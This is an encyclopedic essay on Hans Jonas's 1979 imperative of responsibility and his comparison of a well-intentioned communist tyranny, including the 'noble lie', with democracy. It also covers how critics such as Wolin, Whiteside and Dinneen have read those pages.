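# Authoritarian rule as the price of surviving technology: Hans Jonas's 1979 argument, its critics and the debate over AI

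## What is the ethics of responsibility?

The ethics of responsibility is a theory in moral philosophy that people alive now have duties to the human future, because their technology has become powerful enough to destroy it. The German-American philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) developed it in the 1970s, thinking mainly of damage to the biosphere and the re-engineering of human beings. The theory also became political, because Jonas doubted that elected governments could carry out these duties. In his main book on the subject, published in 1979, he asked whether a well-meaning tyranny might do better. The same question has since come up in the debate over artificial intelligence.

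Jonas, who weighed the advantages of tyranny in 1979, had lost his country and his mother to the Nazis. He came from a Jewish family in Mönchengladbach and took his doctorate at Marburg in 1928 under Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential German philosophers of the century. In 1933 Heidegger joined the Nazi Party and Jonas left for England, and later for Palestine, vowing to return to Germany only as a soldier in a conquering army. He enlisted with the British in 1940, served in their Jewish Brigade in Italy, and entered Germany at the end of the war, where he learned that his mother had been murdered at Auschwitz. Wiese's *The Life and Thought of Hans Jonas* includes a poem in which Jonas, at eighty-four, recalled both the vow and the murder. From 1955 to 1976 he was a professor at the New School for Social Research in New York. He never forgave Heidegger. According to Chernilo's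 *Responsibility* (2017), Jonas took the case as a challenge to philosophy as a whole, asking what genius is worth if the philosopher's most basic moral and political judgement fails.

### Why older ethics no longer sufficed

Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that all earlier ethics rested on three assumptions: that the human condition is fixed, that people can readily work out from it what is good for them, and that human action, and so human responsibility, has a short reach. The essay, based on Jonas's 1972 lecture of the same title, opens with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. In the chorus, people plough the earth year after year and net the creatures of the sea, yet the earth remains "deathless" and unwearied. Jonas took the lines to mean that people could do nature no lasting harm, so that their treatment of it was a matter of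 skill rather than morals, and morality applied to their dealings with each other in the city.

The old rules suited that setting. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" and Immanuel Kant's demand never to treat anyone merely as a means both concern people living at the same time as the person acting. Following such rules also took no expert knowledge. Kant thought ordinary intelligence was enough to know one's duty, and nobody blamed a person for the remote and unintended results of a well-considered act. Jonas thought all of this still held for everyday dealings, but that a growing realm of collective action had overshadowed those dealings.

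In that realm the effects of human action spread across the planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so later actors face a situation unlike the one the first actors faced, and past experience is a poor guide. Jonas argued that because people can now damage the whole biosphere, they are responsible for it, and that finding out the consequences of their actions becomes a duty in its own right. But their ability to predict lags behind their power to act. Jonas concluded that the new ethics must include admitting ignorance, and that this ignorance is a reason for restraint.

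Jonas was at least as worried about the use of technology on human beings themselves. His examples were extending the human lifespan, controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes, and genetically designing future people. He thought behaviour control could easily move from relieving a patient's distress to relieving society of difficult individuals, and he asked whether schools would one day drug children to make them willing to learn. He thought each such short cut takes away some of a person's dignity, even with their consent.

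### The imperative of responsibility

Jonas proposed a new rule, the imperative of responsibility, which requires that the effects of people's actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". In its negative form, the rule forbids people to endanger the conditions under which humanity can go on indefinitely. Bare survival would not satisfy the rule, because the life that continues must be "genuine".

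He explained it by contrast with Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as laws for everybody. This is a test of consistency. A false promise fails it because promises would mean nothing if everyone made false ones. Jonas pointed out that there is no such contradiction in the idea of humanity coming to an end, or of the living gaining their happiness through the misery or non-existence of later generations. It is equally consistent for the living to suffer for the sake of later generations. If the series of generations ought to continue, the reason must be something other than consistency.

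The two rules are also meant for different audiences. Kant asked individuals to imagine their private choices becoming universal law, though nobody supposes they really will. Jonas addressed the makers of public policy, because only collective action works on the scale he had in mind, and its effects do become universal as they build up. A single person can obey Kant's rule at any moment, but no one can secure what Jonas's rule demands by acting alone, so his ethics needs a theory of government.

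The hardest part of the theory is explaining where the obligation comes from. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), Jonas held that only metaphysics could explain why there should be people in the world at all. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, reconstructs the argument step by step. Living things have purposes, the first of which is to stay alive. Achieving a purpose is good, and failing to achieve it is bad. The capacity to have purposes is then good in itself, and whatever is good in itself has a claim on any being that can respond to it. Only human beings can take on responsibility, so responsibility can exist only as long as they do.

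Philosophers since David Hume have objected to this kind of attempt to derive what ought to be from what is. Theis finds the argument unclear at its most important step, where having purposes becomes a good in itself. Jonas partly conceded the point. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote in which Jonas admitted exploiting "a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. Chernilo finds something naive, even troubling, in such a direct appeal to nature. These objections do limited damage to the rest of the theory, because anyone who believes for other reasons that humanity ought to go on can accept the imperative without the metaphysics. On Chernilo's account, Jonas himself thought disputes over foundations were less important than the practical danger.

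Responsibility in this sense is one-sided. One of Jonas's models for it was the duty of parents to a newborn, who has agreed to nothing and whose helplessness alone obliges those who can help. The other was the statesman, who seeks power to take responsibility for a community. Theis notes that the comparison is imperfect, because parents raise a child until it can run its own life, and societies do not grow up in that way. The comparison is also awkward for a democrat, since parents do not need their child's consent. Jonas did set one limit on the statesman, who must do nothing that would prevent others like him from following.

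The sociologist Max Weber used the phrase "ethics of responsibility" in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* for the attitude of politicians who answer for the foreseeable results of their decisions. He contrasted them with politicians who follow their convictions and leave the results to God. Weber described how politicians should decide, whatever cause they serve, whereas Jonas's theory prescribes a cause, the continued existence of humanity.

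### The heuristics of fear

Duties to a remote future require some idea of what could go wrong in it, but no one can forecast that reliably. Jonas relied instead on a "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being a method of discovery. In the foreword to his 1979 book, he proposed using the anticipated danger itself as a compass, because people find out what they must protect in human beings only when they foresee its distortion. One of his examples was Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a state keeps its citizens content by breeding and drugs. Readers who recoil from that society learn something about what they value, even if the story is improbable.

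In the 1973 essay Jonas had written that fear could be enough against dangers close enough to hit the living, but not against distant ones. By 1979 he was arguing that people had a duty to cultivate the fear they lacked. As Dinneen sets out the passage, people must first picture the distant calamity, using the best science available, and then train their feelings until it moves them. Jonas contrasted this with the fear of violent death in Thomas Hobbes, which overcomes people without any effort on their part. He thought that ordinary fear could for the most part prevent a nuclear war. He worried more about the slow catastrophe of rising production, consumption and population, which never frightens anyone enough at any single moment.

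Jonas also used fear as a rule for decisions. When forecasts conflict, the prophecy of doom should count for more than the prophecy of bliss, because the stakes are so large and prediction is so weak. This rule rests on a stricter principle, that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". Existence means physical survival, and essence is what people would lose if they survived but were drugged or engineered into contentment. Theis complains that Jonas only sketched this "true" human being, and wonders whether the sketch draws on the biblical idea of man made in God's image. The vagueness matters because the principle protects essence as firmly as existence, and a regime, like a technology, can deform people.

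Jonas did make an exception for emergencies. *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, a University of Vienna sheet of extracts from the book, includes a passage in which he accepts that someone may in some circumstances stake everything other people have to avert the greatest evil, but not to pursue the greatest good. He used this distinction to argue against technological gambles, which people take to improve what they have rather than to save it. But a government that claimed to be preventing extinction would fall within the exception.

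The preference for bad forecasts gives no guidance when every option has a bad forecast, as when giving up a technology would cause famine. It is also hard to test. Jonas observed that prophets of doom speak in order to prevent the doom, so "to have been wrong may be their merit". That is a fair defence of the prophets, but when a predicted disaster does not happen, we cannot tell from its absence whether the warning worked or was groundless.

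### Representative government and the unborn

A democracy is a government whose citizens can choose and remove their rulers in competitive elections, with enough freedom of speech and association to make the choice real. Under an autocracy, or authoritarian government, people have no such means of removing their rulers. Tyranny here means rule without the consent of the governed, whatever the motive, and a benevolent tyranny is one whose rulers are well informed and aim at the common good. In the tradition that goes back to Plato and Aristotle, tyranny meant lawless rule for the ruler's own benefit, so a benevolent tyranny would be a contradiction in terms. Totalitarianism is autocracy in which the state tries to direct the whole of social life, including private belief, usually through a single party with an official doctrine. Many other autocracies leave private life largely alone as long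 as nobody challenges the rulers.

Jonas discussed government in two short paragraphs near the end of the 1973 essay. He argued that a state may acknowledge a right in the abstract, but its agencies respect that right in practice because they are accountable to living people who can make themselves heard. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," he wrote, and by the time the unborn can complain, the culprits will be gone. He concluded that representative government, working by its normal principles and mechanics, was inadequate to the new duties.

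Jonas established only that a democracy's concern for the distant future depends on the goodwill of the living, and that future people cannot enforce that concern if the goodwill runs out. The same gap in accountability exists under autocracy, since the unborn cannot petition or overthrow an autocrat either. It also doesn't follow that voters care only about themselves. Many vote with their children in mind, and care for children was Jonas's own model of responsibility. He did not compare democracy with other forms of government on this point until 1979.

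In his 1973 essay, Jonas treated the problem as the extreme case of an old one, the power of the wise: how can ideas that serve nobody's self-interest have any force in politics? He named no institution and left open the practical question, "What force shall represent the future in the present?", because he thought people must know what the future requires before they settle who is to enforce it. He admitted he was stuck on that first step, since modern science had supplied the new powers while wearing away belief in any norm that might govern them. A sense of the sacred could have provided an unconditional veto, but he thought religion no longer had enough hold on people to supply one, so ethics would have to rest on reason. He tried to build that theory in his 1979 book.

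## What did Jonas say in 1979 about tyranny and democracy?

In the fifth chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, titled in English "Responsibility Today: Endangered Future and the Idea of Progress", Jonas returned to the question of what force could represent the future. He now had a theory of what people owe to later generations, and he asked which political system of the 1970s was most likely to act on it. He first listed the advantages a communist dictatorship would have in principle, then asked whether any actual communist state would use them. The remarks about tyranny and lying that his critics quote come from that list, and he took back much of it within a few pages.

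In a passage that Dinneen quotes, Jonas also said the comparison held only on the assumption that "we live in an apocalyptic situation", with a universal catastrophe ahead if things continue on their present course.

### Power over power

Jonas traced the danger to the success of a programme set out by Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who argued in the early seventeenth century that knowledge of nature would give people power over it. Industrial societies used up more and more of the planet to raise their standard of living, while the population kept growing. The well-off can choose to consume less, but a crowded and impoverished humanity would have to plunder the planet just to stay alive. Jonas expected the plunder to become more brutal until the planet could supply no more, and he wrote that the death and genocide this would bring were beyond imagining.

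Jonas described three degrees of power. The first was people's power over a nature that seemed inexhaustible. In the second, that power escaped their control, because a technological society is under constant pressure to do whatever its inventions make possible. Jonas thought people now needed a third, a "power over power", to regain control before they ran into the limits of nature. He did not think they could get it by giving up power, since only a greater power could stop this pressure.

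Jonas argued that no individual's insight, sense of responsibility or fear was enough for that task, so the new power had to come from society. He thought it clear that only very severe discipline, imposed by the state, could make people put the long-term demands of the future ahead of their present advantage.

Jonas hardly argued for this last step, though much of the chapter depends on it. His earlier point that the unborn have no lobby does not show that citizens could never agree to restrain themselves by law. Some pages later he left open the possibility that they would, but he thought nobody could responsibly count on it.

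### Why he looked to communism

Jonas saw the "free" economies of the West (the quotation marks are his) as the source of the dynamism he feared, so he considered Marxism, the main alternative of his day. Marxists had a view about the future of humanity as a whole and dared to demand any sacrifice from the living for its sake. Where they governed, they could enforce that demand. He found it much harder to see how the capitalist West could do anything similar.

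Jonas was not a Marxist. In much of the rest of the book he attacked Ernst Bloch, the German Marxist philosopher who in *The Principle of Hope* (1959) looked forward to a classless society where true human beings would appear for the first time. Jonas thought this dream was false and, for a crowded planet, dangerous. In the section "Is Marxism or Capitalism Better Fitted to Counter the Danger?" he therefore compared the two systems only as means of restraining technology to avert a catastrophe, a goal foreign to both, and left aside which gives people the better life. He called the result a first attempt that nobody could yet check against experience.

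Jonas first acknowledged the difficulty that Marxists loved technology at least as much as capitalists did. Socialism had arisen with the machine, because only machines could produce enough to make an equal share worth a revolution. Every communist government had since pushed industrial growth to catch up with the capitalists and overtake them. Jonas replied that a Marxist state could master technology only if it stopped promising salvation and took on the humbler job of preventing ruin. Marxists had seen the classless society as the fulfilment of humanity's dreams, but it would now be a condition for getting humanity through a critical period. He admitted that such a Marxism would be almost unrecognizable. He was therefore asking about a form of government that did not exist, although he had started with communism partly because there were already communist governments.

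### What planners could save

Competing firms waste a great deal and create wants for goods that nobody had missed. Jonas thought that planners who produced for collective needs could avoid much of this and use fewer natural resources. He considered this an important advantage in theory, then gave reasons why it might be worth little in practice.

Central bureaucracies make mistakes at the top and encourage servility lower down. Officials who reliably carry out good decisions from the centre carry out bad ones just as reliably, and the damage then reaches everywhere. Fewer people are able to repair it, because subordinates who are not allowed to take the initiative lose the habit of improvising. Jonas thought a competitive economy was more flexible in this respect. His point applies well beyond economics. When a government has one chance to avoid an irreversible disaster, reliable obedience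 makes its errors more damaging.

Jonas also saw advantages in the profit motive. A firm with competitors has to keep its costs down to survive, and even a monopoly has investors who can lose money, whereas officials who run a state economy have nothing to lose. He concluded that the profit motive makes production rational but consumption irrational. He still thought need was a more rational starting point than profit, but the outcome depends on what the rulers count as a need, which could include armaments. The only gain he considered certain was that the state would lose one motive for waste, the invention of artificial wants. This gain is modest, because a government that does not advertise can still use up a country's resources building tanks.

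### The advantages of tyranny

Jonas put more weight on the power to do unpopular things. The leaders of an autocracy can make decisions without the consent of the people affected. They meet passive resistance at most, and if their administration is reliable, they can be sure that officials will carry the decisions out. They can therefore take measures that people would never have chosen for themselves and that a democracy would hardly adopt, especially if those measures hurt the majority. Jonas wrote that the threatened future required exactly such measures and would require them more and more.

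He called these the advantages of any tyranny, but said it had to be, in the English wording that Dinneen quotes, a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". The argument depends largely on this qualification, because freedom from consent makes it easier to impose any measure, including a disastrous one. That freedom is an advantage only in rulers who fit the description, and a danger in any others.

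Jonas did not decide whether a tyranny of this kind was more likely to come from the left or the right. But communist tyranny already existed, and he described it as the first and so far the only offer. He judged that, in its techniques of power, it seemed better suited to his uncomfortable purposes than the combination of democracy, liberalism and capitalism. This is the most favourable thing he said about dictatorship in the comparison, and it concerns a government's ability to achieve its aims, whatever they are.

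Jonas believed that only an elite could take on, morally and intellectually, responsibility for the distant future. The real problem, he said, was how such an elite would arise and how it would get the power it needed. He said he would deal only with the question of power for the moment, and in the comparison that followed he proposed no way of finding the right people. He also did not say why an elite had to rule. Forecasting the effects of technology takes expert knowledge, but voters and parliaments can take advice from experts without handing the government over to them.

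### A habit of going without

Jonas thought terror could make people obey, but he considered it undesirable in itself and doubted its usefulness over a long period. In his view, people who have to make sacrifices for decades must identify with their government, even if it is a dictatorship. He thought communists had a great advantage here because they preached a public morality in which everyone lived for the community and gave things up for it. He added that even lip service to this morality was worth something. The founders of the revolution had lived by it themselves, and their "spirit of frugality, alien to capitalist society" survived at least as a habit.

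But early capitalism had also been ascetic, and this faded as capitalist societies grew rich. Jonas thought people who had lived in plenty were very unlikely to become ascetic again without some new religion, which nobody could predict. He saw no reason to expect communists to stay ascetic if they grew rich too. Soviet and Chinese citizens lived more frugally than Americans, but their economies also produced fewer goods, so nobody could tell whether they would have chosen to live that way.

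Jonas thought communist countries were lucky in one respect, because they had industrialized late and abundance had had little time to spoil their people. They might shift almost without noticing from saving for future wealth to avoiding extreme poverty. He thought China had the best prospects because it had industrialized last. He also considered it essential, against a planetary danger, that countries make sacrifices for other parts of the world, since natural wealth is so unevenly spread. But he had seen no sign that either of the two communist powers would do so.

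### The noble lie

Marxism inspired an enthusiasm in its followers that capitalism could not match, and Jonas asked whether that enthusiasm could serve a different goal. People had accepted hardship because they expected it to lead to utopia. He doubted that they would feel the same about "humanity tightening its belt" if no utopia would follow.

Rulers might get round this by continuing to promise the classless paradise while secretly steering people towards a permanently modest way of life. They would then give "effect to the principle of fear under the mask of the principle of hope", the latter principle being Bloch's. Jonas wrote that the idea did not frighten him, and he enjoyed its irony. Marxists had prided themselves on exposing "false consciousness", meaning beliefs that serve a ruling class's interests without anyone having planned it. Here the rulers would know the truth and cultivate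 the false belief on purpose.

The precedent was Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates proposes to tell the citizens that a god mixed gold, silver, or iron and bronze into their souls, so that each will accept his place in the city. Jonas called such mass deception a "dangerous game", but he suspected it might be "all that politics will eventually have to offer". Dinneen reports that Jonas, in a note, recommended the *Republic* as a "good stiffener against liberal naiveté".

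Jonas then found a serious flaw in the plan. It needs an elite with secret loyalties and aims, people who have stopped believing in the official doctrine but go on running the state that teaches it. He thought such people were less likely to emerge in a society that drills everyone in a doctrine than in a free one, where people form their opinions independently. Once in office, though, they would have far less power in a free society than under communism, where a conspiracy of leaders for the good would have absolute power and the psychological force of the ideal it used as a pretext. Jonas left the matter there. This flaw harms his proposal more than any moral objection to lying, because it remains even if the lie is justified.

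Jonas then said he was on slippery ground, where a newcomer felt uncomfortable, and preferred to leave the subject to political scientists. They might need "a new Machiavelli", though this one would have to teach "in strict esotericism", meaning only to initiates. Jonas expected readers to accuse him of cynicism and chose not to respond by declaring his good intentions.

But Jonas would have preferred, on both moral and practical grounds, that people at large understand their situation and willingly make sacrifices for their descendants, and for the poor of other countries, generations before necessity forced them to. He saw little evidence that they would, but he thought human beings too unfathomable to rule it out. He was just as divided at the end of his list of advantages. If people could not bear the truth, he wrote, "the good lie must do service", but he immediately wondered if he was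 underestimating them. Perhaps "the grim truth can also inspire", in the end even the many, and he called this "the better hope in dark times".

### Equality, and the exclusion of democracy

Jonas thought equality was the one advantage of Marxism that came from its content and not just from the way Marxists held power. A policy of retrenchment would set off countless protests, which the government would have to answer without offending people's sense of justice. If citizens suspected that the privileged were getting off lightly, it would have to use force. Jonas wrote that citizens in class societies will always suspect this and are usually right. He considered visible fairness indispensable to the policy. Rulers could use the promise of utopia only as long as they did not act on it, but equality would serve them better the more real it was. Where equality fell short, they still had to make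 it appear real ("it must look that way").

Jonas recognized that the communist states fell far short of a classless society. Bureaucrats openly took extra benefits, and Russians dominated the other Soviet nationalities. He thought some corruption always comes with power, and he was prepared to tolerate striking inequalities as long as officials could not pass their privileges on to their children. He was more worried that the people below had no control over the people above.

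Jonas discussed democracy almost in passing. He conceded that if it were an option, he would no longer prefer socialism as a guarantee of fairness, because voters who can elect and dismiss their representatives can hold them to account. But he had assumed all along that it was not an option. In a parenthesis, he said that present interests always come first in a democracy, which made it unfit, at least for the time being, for a harsh policy of self-denial. He regretted that he therefore had to compare only different kinds of tyranny.

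Jonas therefore assumed that democracy would do worse without showing it, even though he had admitted that it was strongest on fairness. If credible fairness is indispensable, and voters can enforce it better than any party of incorruptible officials, that should count as evidence that democracies can ask more of their people. Jonas never weighed this evidence against the reluctance of elected governments to ask for anything painful. When he compared advantages, he found Marxism ahead of other dictatorships in discipline and public trust, provided its rulers agreed on what had to come first. He called this condition extremely hypothetical, and elsewhere the great conditional.

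### How communist states were likely to behave

Jonas had argued that a sober Marxism would have the better chance of dealing with the danger. In the next section, "Examining the Abstract Chances in the Concrete", he turned from Marxism in general to existing Marxist governments and parties, and asked how likely these governments were to recognize and take that chance.

Jonas observed that private profit had gone under communism, but that a whole nation can also seek profit at the expense of others. He could imagine a communist empire exploiting the raw materials of foreign peoples as brutally as the colonial powers had, possibly with help from those peoples' own communists. Official ideology would not prevent this, because "socialism in one country", the policy of building socialism in the Soviet Union without waiting for revolution elsewhere, had already merged with patriotism and power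 politics.

As evidence, he cited the 1974 population conference in Bucharest. China seemed to be succeeding in curbing its population growth, which Jonas called a brilliant example of what a communist regime can achieve. Yet by his account, the Chinese urged poor countries at the conference not to let the "imperialists" talk them into doing the same, since lower growth might help the imperialists by calming the world's tensions too soon. In a note, he guessed that China wanted the Third World to be numerous, as a future ally, and wretched enough to explode against the rich. If Jonas read the episode correctly, it is strong evidence against benevolent tyranny, because the Chinese government had the knowledge and power he was looking for and used them at home while advising other countries to do what it knew was harmful.

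Communist governments were also under pressure from outside. They existed alongside prosperous capitalist countries and had to offer their people something comparable. The arms race drove them to exploit their resources to the utmost, and they could not neglect consumers either if they wanted stability at home. Jonas wrote that every modern industrial society, including the Soviet Union, sins against the earth.

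Their faith in technology made matters worse. Jonas remembered early Soviet slogans that equated socialism with electrification, and the celebration of tractors and great industrial works as contributions to the cause. He found this merely childish. He thought it more serious that Moscow later condemned Malthusianism, the doctrine that population tends to outgrow the food supply, as a bourgeois class theory. Soviet officials announced that under socialism science could produce enough food for any number of people. Because the government officially denied natural limits, it was badly placed to keep its people within them.

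Jonas drew a darker lesson from the case of Trofim Lysenko, the state-backed Soviet agronomist who rejected modern genetics and taught that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired from the environment. Jonas focused on why this idea was attractive. If the environment shapes heredity, a government that plans society can also plan human nature. Once communists had abandoned Lysenko's error, Jonas expected them to adopt Western genetic techniques with fewer scruples than the West, where remnants of religion and tradition still stood in the way. By his own account, then, the regime he was considering as a way to secure human survival was a particular threat to the human essence he also wanted to protect.

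Jonas thought the strongest temptation was utopia itself. Marxists believed that people could develop their true potential only once they were free of material want, so a sincere Marxist had a duty to pursue abundance. Jonas answered that the world could no longer sustain it. The solution had to be contraction, and North Americans and Europeans in particular would have to live less well. He argued that the promise of utopia makes people want more when they have to manage with less. Warning them of a greater evil would be a more truthful policy and, in the long run, a more effective one.

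This is hard to reconcile with the noble lie, because the lie Jonas had described a few pages earlier was that same promise. He insisted that the leaders, at least, must give up the ideal altogether, because anyone who had only postponed it would not be free to make the decisions ahead. He said that how they then told the public was a matter for the art of politics, not philosophy.

### A world state

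Communists could reply that national selfishness was a passing stage that a socialist world government would end. Jonas thought they could get such a government only through a world war, which would leave little to protect. It made no sense to cause a sudden catastrophe in order to avoid the gradual one he was worried about.

Jonas expected a world state to be unstable even if it came about without bloodshed. People in rich regions would see it as a foreign power when it made them give things up, and people in poor regions would do the same when it held back their development. Both would start liberation movements, with all the passion of nationalism. A federation of sovereign socialist republics would be no safer, since its members could have conflicting interests and might go to war over them. Jonas knew of no example of collective altruism in history and saw no reason to expect one.

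He linked the stability of any such arrangement to economic growth. As long as output rises faster than population, every region gets something, and a union can survive even with large inequalities. But Jonas wanted growth to stop, so a world state would be weakest when it began the job it was set up to do. It would have to redistribute existing wealth by force. The quarrel between rich and poor nations would move from foreign policy to domestic politics, and the government could pacify separatists only by abandoning the policy of restraint.

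This reasoning does not depend on socialism, so it applies to any world authority that imposes sacrifices on whole populations. It is weaker against an authority with a narrower task. For example, a body that only stopped people from building one type of weapon would give most people no reason to rebel.

### The moral ranking of free and unfree systems

Later in the chapter, while attacking the idea that humanity makes moral progress, Jonas compared the merits of free and unfree systems. He began by arguing that despotism makes rulers arbitrary and cruel and teaches their subjects cowardice, hypocrisy, denunciation and betrayal, or at best fatalistic indifference. Staying decent under such a regime takes extraordinary virtue, which nobody has a right to demand of the average person. He wrote that we rightly admire the martyrs who manage it, but that no one would approve of the conditions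 that made them necessary, and that Plato himself was looking for a state in which Socrates would not have had to die. Jonas did not connect this with his earlier remarks on frugality, but it is directly relevant to them, because people who have learned to survive by any means are unlikely to make willing sacrifices for strangers who are not yet born.

Jonas thought that every extension of freedom is a bet that people will use it well more often than badly, and that only someone who believes in the innate goodness of human beings can be sure of the result. He thought we must make the bet anyway, because freedom is a moral good in itself and worth large sacrifices, though nobody can say in advance how large.

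Jonas judged that a free system is morally preferable to an unfree one as long as it can protect itself from its own excesses, even where the unfree system would serve important human interests better or more reliably. He conceded that this view reflected a Western prejudice. He likewise preferred the rule of law to arbitrary rule, and a vote in public affairs to permanent guardianship by officials. He said the arrangements he preferred may also be more effective, but need not be, and that they are precarious because freedom can produce crises that could turn it into a new despotism. People also want security and stability, which they can have only by giving up some freedom, so a free society depends on compromises that are never final.

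Jonas's verdict in favour of free government is compatible with what he had said about tyranny, since one can hold that free government is morally better and that people might one day have to give it up. He did not say whether the survival of humanity was among the "important interests" that an unfree system might serve better, and a society consuming its way to ruin would arguably have failed to protect itself from its own excesses. In a note to an earlier chapter, he distinguished between accepting an inevitable authoritarian order gladly and accepting it reluctantly. Later in the book he wrote that the solution lay in a certain direction, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". Dinneen, who reads the pages on tyranny as a warning, takes this to refer to the turn towards austerity.

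| Advantage Jonas saw in communist rule | Doubt he attached to it |
|---|---|
| Planning for need wastes less than production for profit | Errors at the centre spread everywhere, officials have no reason to save, and rulers may count armaments as a need |
| Leaders can impose unpopular measures without consent | They must be well informed, well meaning and agreed on priorities, which he called extremely hypothetical |
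| Citizens are used to frugality | They may be frugal only because goods are scarce, and capitalist societies lost the habit once they grew rich |
| Enthusiasm for utopia could carry people through austerity | Leaders would have to lie about the goal, and the secret elite this requires is likelier to form in a free society |
| Belief in equality makes sacrifices acceptable | Officials take privileges, and the people below them have no means of control |

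## Was he recommending tyranny or warning against it?

Jonas listed the advantages of tyranny, doubted nearly all of them and then judged free government morally better, so people can quote him in support of opposite conclusions. Some readers see him as an apologist for dictatorship, while others think he was describing what would happen if people failed to restrain themselves in time. Jonas endorsed the second reading in 1987, but his explanation then does not fully match what he had written in 1979.

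### A bestseller among politicians

The book did very well for a difficult work of philosophy. In *De la gnosis al Principio responsabilidad*, an interview with Greisch and Gillen (1991), Jonas said he thought the German edition had sold about 30,000 copies before he won the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in 1987, and about 150,000 by the time of the interview. He was surprised and pleased that many politicians had read it. In the summer of 1980 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, named it on television as one of two books he was taking on holiday. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister, told Jonas that he often cited him in speeches. According to a newspaper report that reached Jonas, Christian Democrats and Social Democrats both quoted him in one parliamentary debate and quarrelled over what he had meant. These politicians depended on voters, and presumably valued the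 book's appeal to responsibility, which any party could adopt, more than its remarks on tyranny.

English-speaking readers paid much less attention to Jonas's later work, as Azure observed in a review of his memoirs. Reviewing the English edition in the Claremont Review of Books, one critic reported that Marxism had advantages on paper, but that Marxist governments in practice sought profit and worshipped technology. The reviewer did not treat the comparison as scandalous and worried more that Jonas had given up on Aristotle too early. According to Dinneen, the American historian Richard Wolin later complained that the political chapters remained "entirely neglected".

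### The case against Jonas

Wolin became the best-known critic of these chapters. His book *Heidegger's Children* (2001) is about four of Heidegger's pupils, Hannah Arendt, Karl Löwith, Jonas and Herbert Marcuse, and, according to the Boston Review, Heidegger's influence on them. Wolin thought that Arendt wanted to leave public affairs to a self-selected elite, and that Löwith shared Heidegger's prejudice against liberalism and constitutional government. He considered Jonas deeply reactionary too, and pointed to the pages where Jonas contemplates a benign tyranny that would curb people's destructive habits, if necessary with a noble lie.

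Jonas did write those pages, and his claim that only an elite could take on responsibility for the distant future sounds much like the elitism Wolin found in Arendt. But Heidegger is not the only possible source. Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, points out that a 1976 article by Jonas, which already contained the main elements of his idea of responsibility, referred explicitly to the economist Robert Heilbroner, who two years earlier had doubted that democracies could manage the scarcities ahead. Jonas excluded democracy because he thought it always puts present interests first, and that claim about how people vote is true or false regardless of what he learned from Heidegger. Wolin's reading also fits badly with Jonas's moral preference for free government.

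In *Precautionary Politics* (2006), Dinneen reports, the political scientist Kerry Whiteside faulted Jonas for comparing real democracies with an idealized communism. Whiteside also thought that Jonas's reliance on science led to authoritarian conclusions, because most people find the natural sciences hard to understand and don't want to cut back anyway, so those who do understand would have to overrule them. Dinneen correctly replies that Jonas went on to examine the difficulties of actual communist states, with specific examples, but this answers only half of the objection to the comparison. Jonas imagined a communism without its utopian hopes and then checked it against the Soviet Union and China, but he never imagined a democracy reformed to look after the future.

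Jonas was less confident in science than Whiteside's second point suggests. Dinneen quotes Jonas as saying that the philosopher has "nothing to say, only to listen" about where nature's limits lie. Jonas also warned, in another passage Dinneen quotes, that all quantitative predictions were still uncertain. If specialists do not know where the limits are, their expertise gives them a weak claim to power. Jonas did not draw this conclusion, though it counts against the well-informed tyranny he had in mind.

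In *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization*, Jokubaitis (2021) goes further, arguing that Jonas's ethics is inseparable from paternalism and leads to a defence of total government control, which could dehumanize the people it was supposed to protect. The book gives some support to the charge of paternalism. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, about descendants who might not mind having lost their dignity, Jonas wrote that "we consult not our successors' wishes" but an obligation that stands above them and us. One can easily extend this reasoning to living people. The charge that his ethics leads to a defence of total control is much harder to sustain, given what he wrote about the damage despotism does to its subjects.

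### Tyranny as a cautionary tale

Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the pages on tyranny as an example of the heuristics of fear. On his account, Jonas used tyranny as he had used *Brave New World*, picturing a bad future so that people would avoid it. If people believe that only a dictatorship could save them after further delay, they have a reason to cut back now, while they can still choose how. The noble lie serves the same purpose, because readers who dislike the idea of being deceived by their rulers can make the deception unnecessary by facing the truth. Dinneen compares this to an interpretation of the *Republic* in which Plato describes an ideal city to cure people of political idealism.

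This explains a lot. The heuristics of fear can be applied to political freedom as well as to anything else, and Jonas had said plainly that he would prefer voluntary sacrifices.

But Jonas did little to make tyranny frightening in the pages he wrote about it. When he wanted readers to recoil from Bloch's utopia, he described what was repellent about it, whereas here he listed tyranny's advantages and wrote that ruling by deception did not frighten him. The method also poses a difficulty, since tyranny has advantages in his argument only because ecological ruin would be worse. A reader who accepts that comparison may decide that dictatorship is the lesser evil and stop resisting it.

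Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, comes close to this conclusion. He describes an "eco-authoritarian dilemma", in which people will not tolerate the measures needed to protect nature. He thinks only a scientifically realistic picture of the catastrophe can make these measures tolerable, because it makes prevention look like the lesser evil and gives the government some of the legitimacy of science. He distinguishes this rational fear from a paranoid fear that encourages authoritarianism. Dinneen expects fear to make coercive authority unnecessary, whereas Coronel Tarancón expects it to make such authority acceptable. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad forecast cannot settle the matter, since ecological ruin and tyranny are both bad forecasts.

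The phrase "freely if possible, compelled if necessary" is hard to square with the view that Jonas was only warning. He did not specify who or what would do the compelling, and he may partly have meant scarcity. Yet he wrote that the solution lay in this direction in either case, whereas in a pure warning, compulsion would be what happens when people fail to find a solution. His claim about the elite is even harder to explain as a warning, because he did not make it depend on people waiting too long. He qualified that claim with the hope that most people might eventually bear the truth, but he did not withdraw it.

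Dinneen concedes much of this. He accepts that Jonas thought lying might become necessary as a last resort, and that Jonas would choose a sobered Marxism as the form of government if tyranny were needed. He also wonders if Jonas was himself the "new Machiavelli", with a hidden teaching. Nobody can test that suggestion, because if Jonas was hiding his real view, any plain statement in the book could be part of the disguise.

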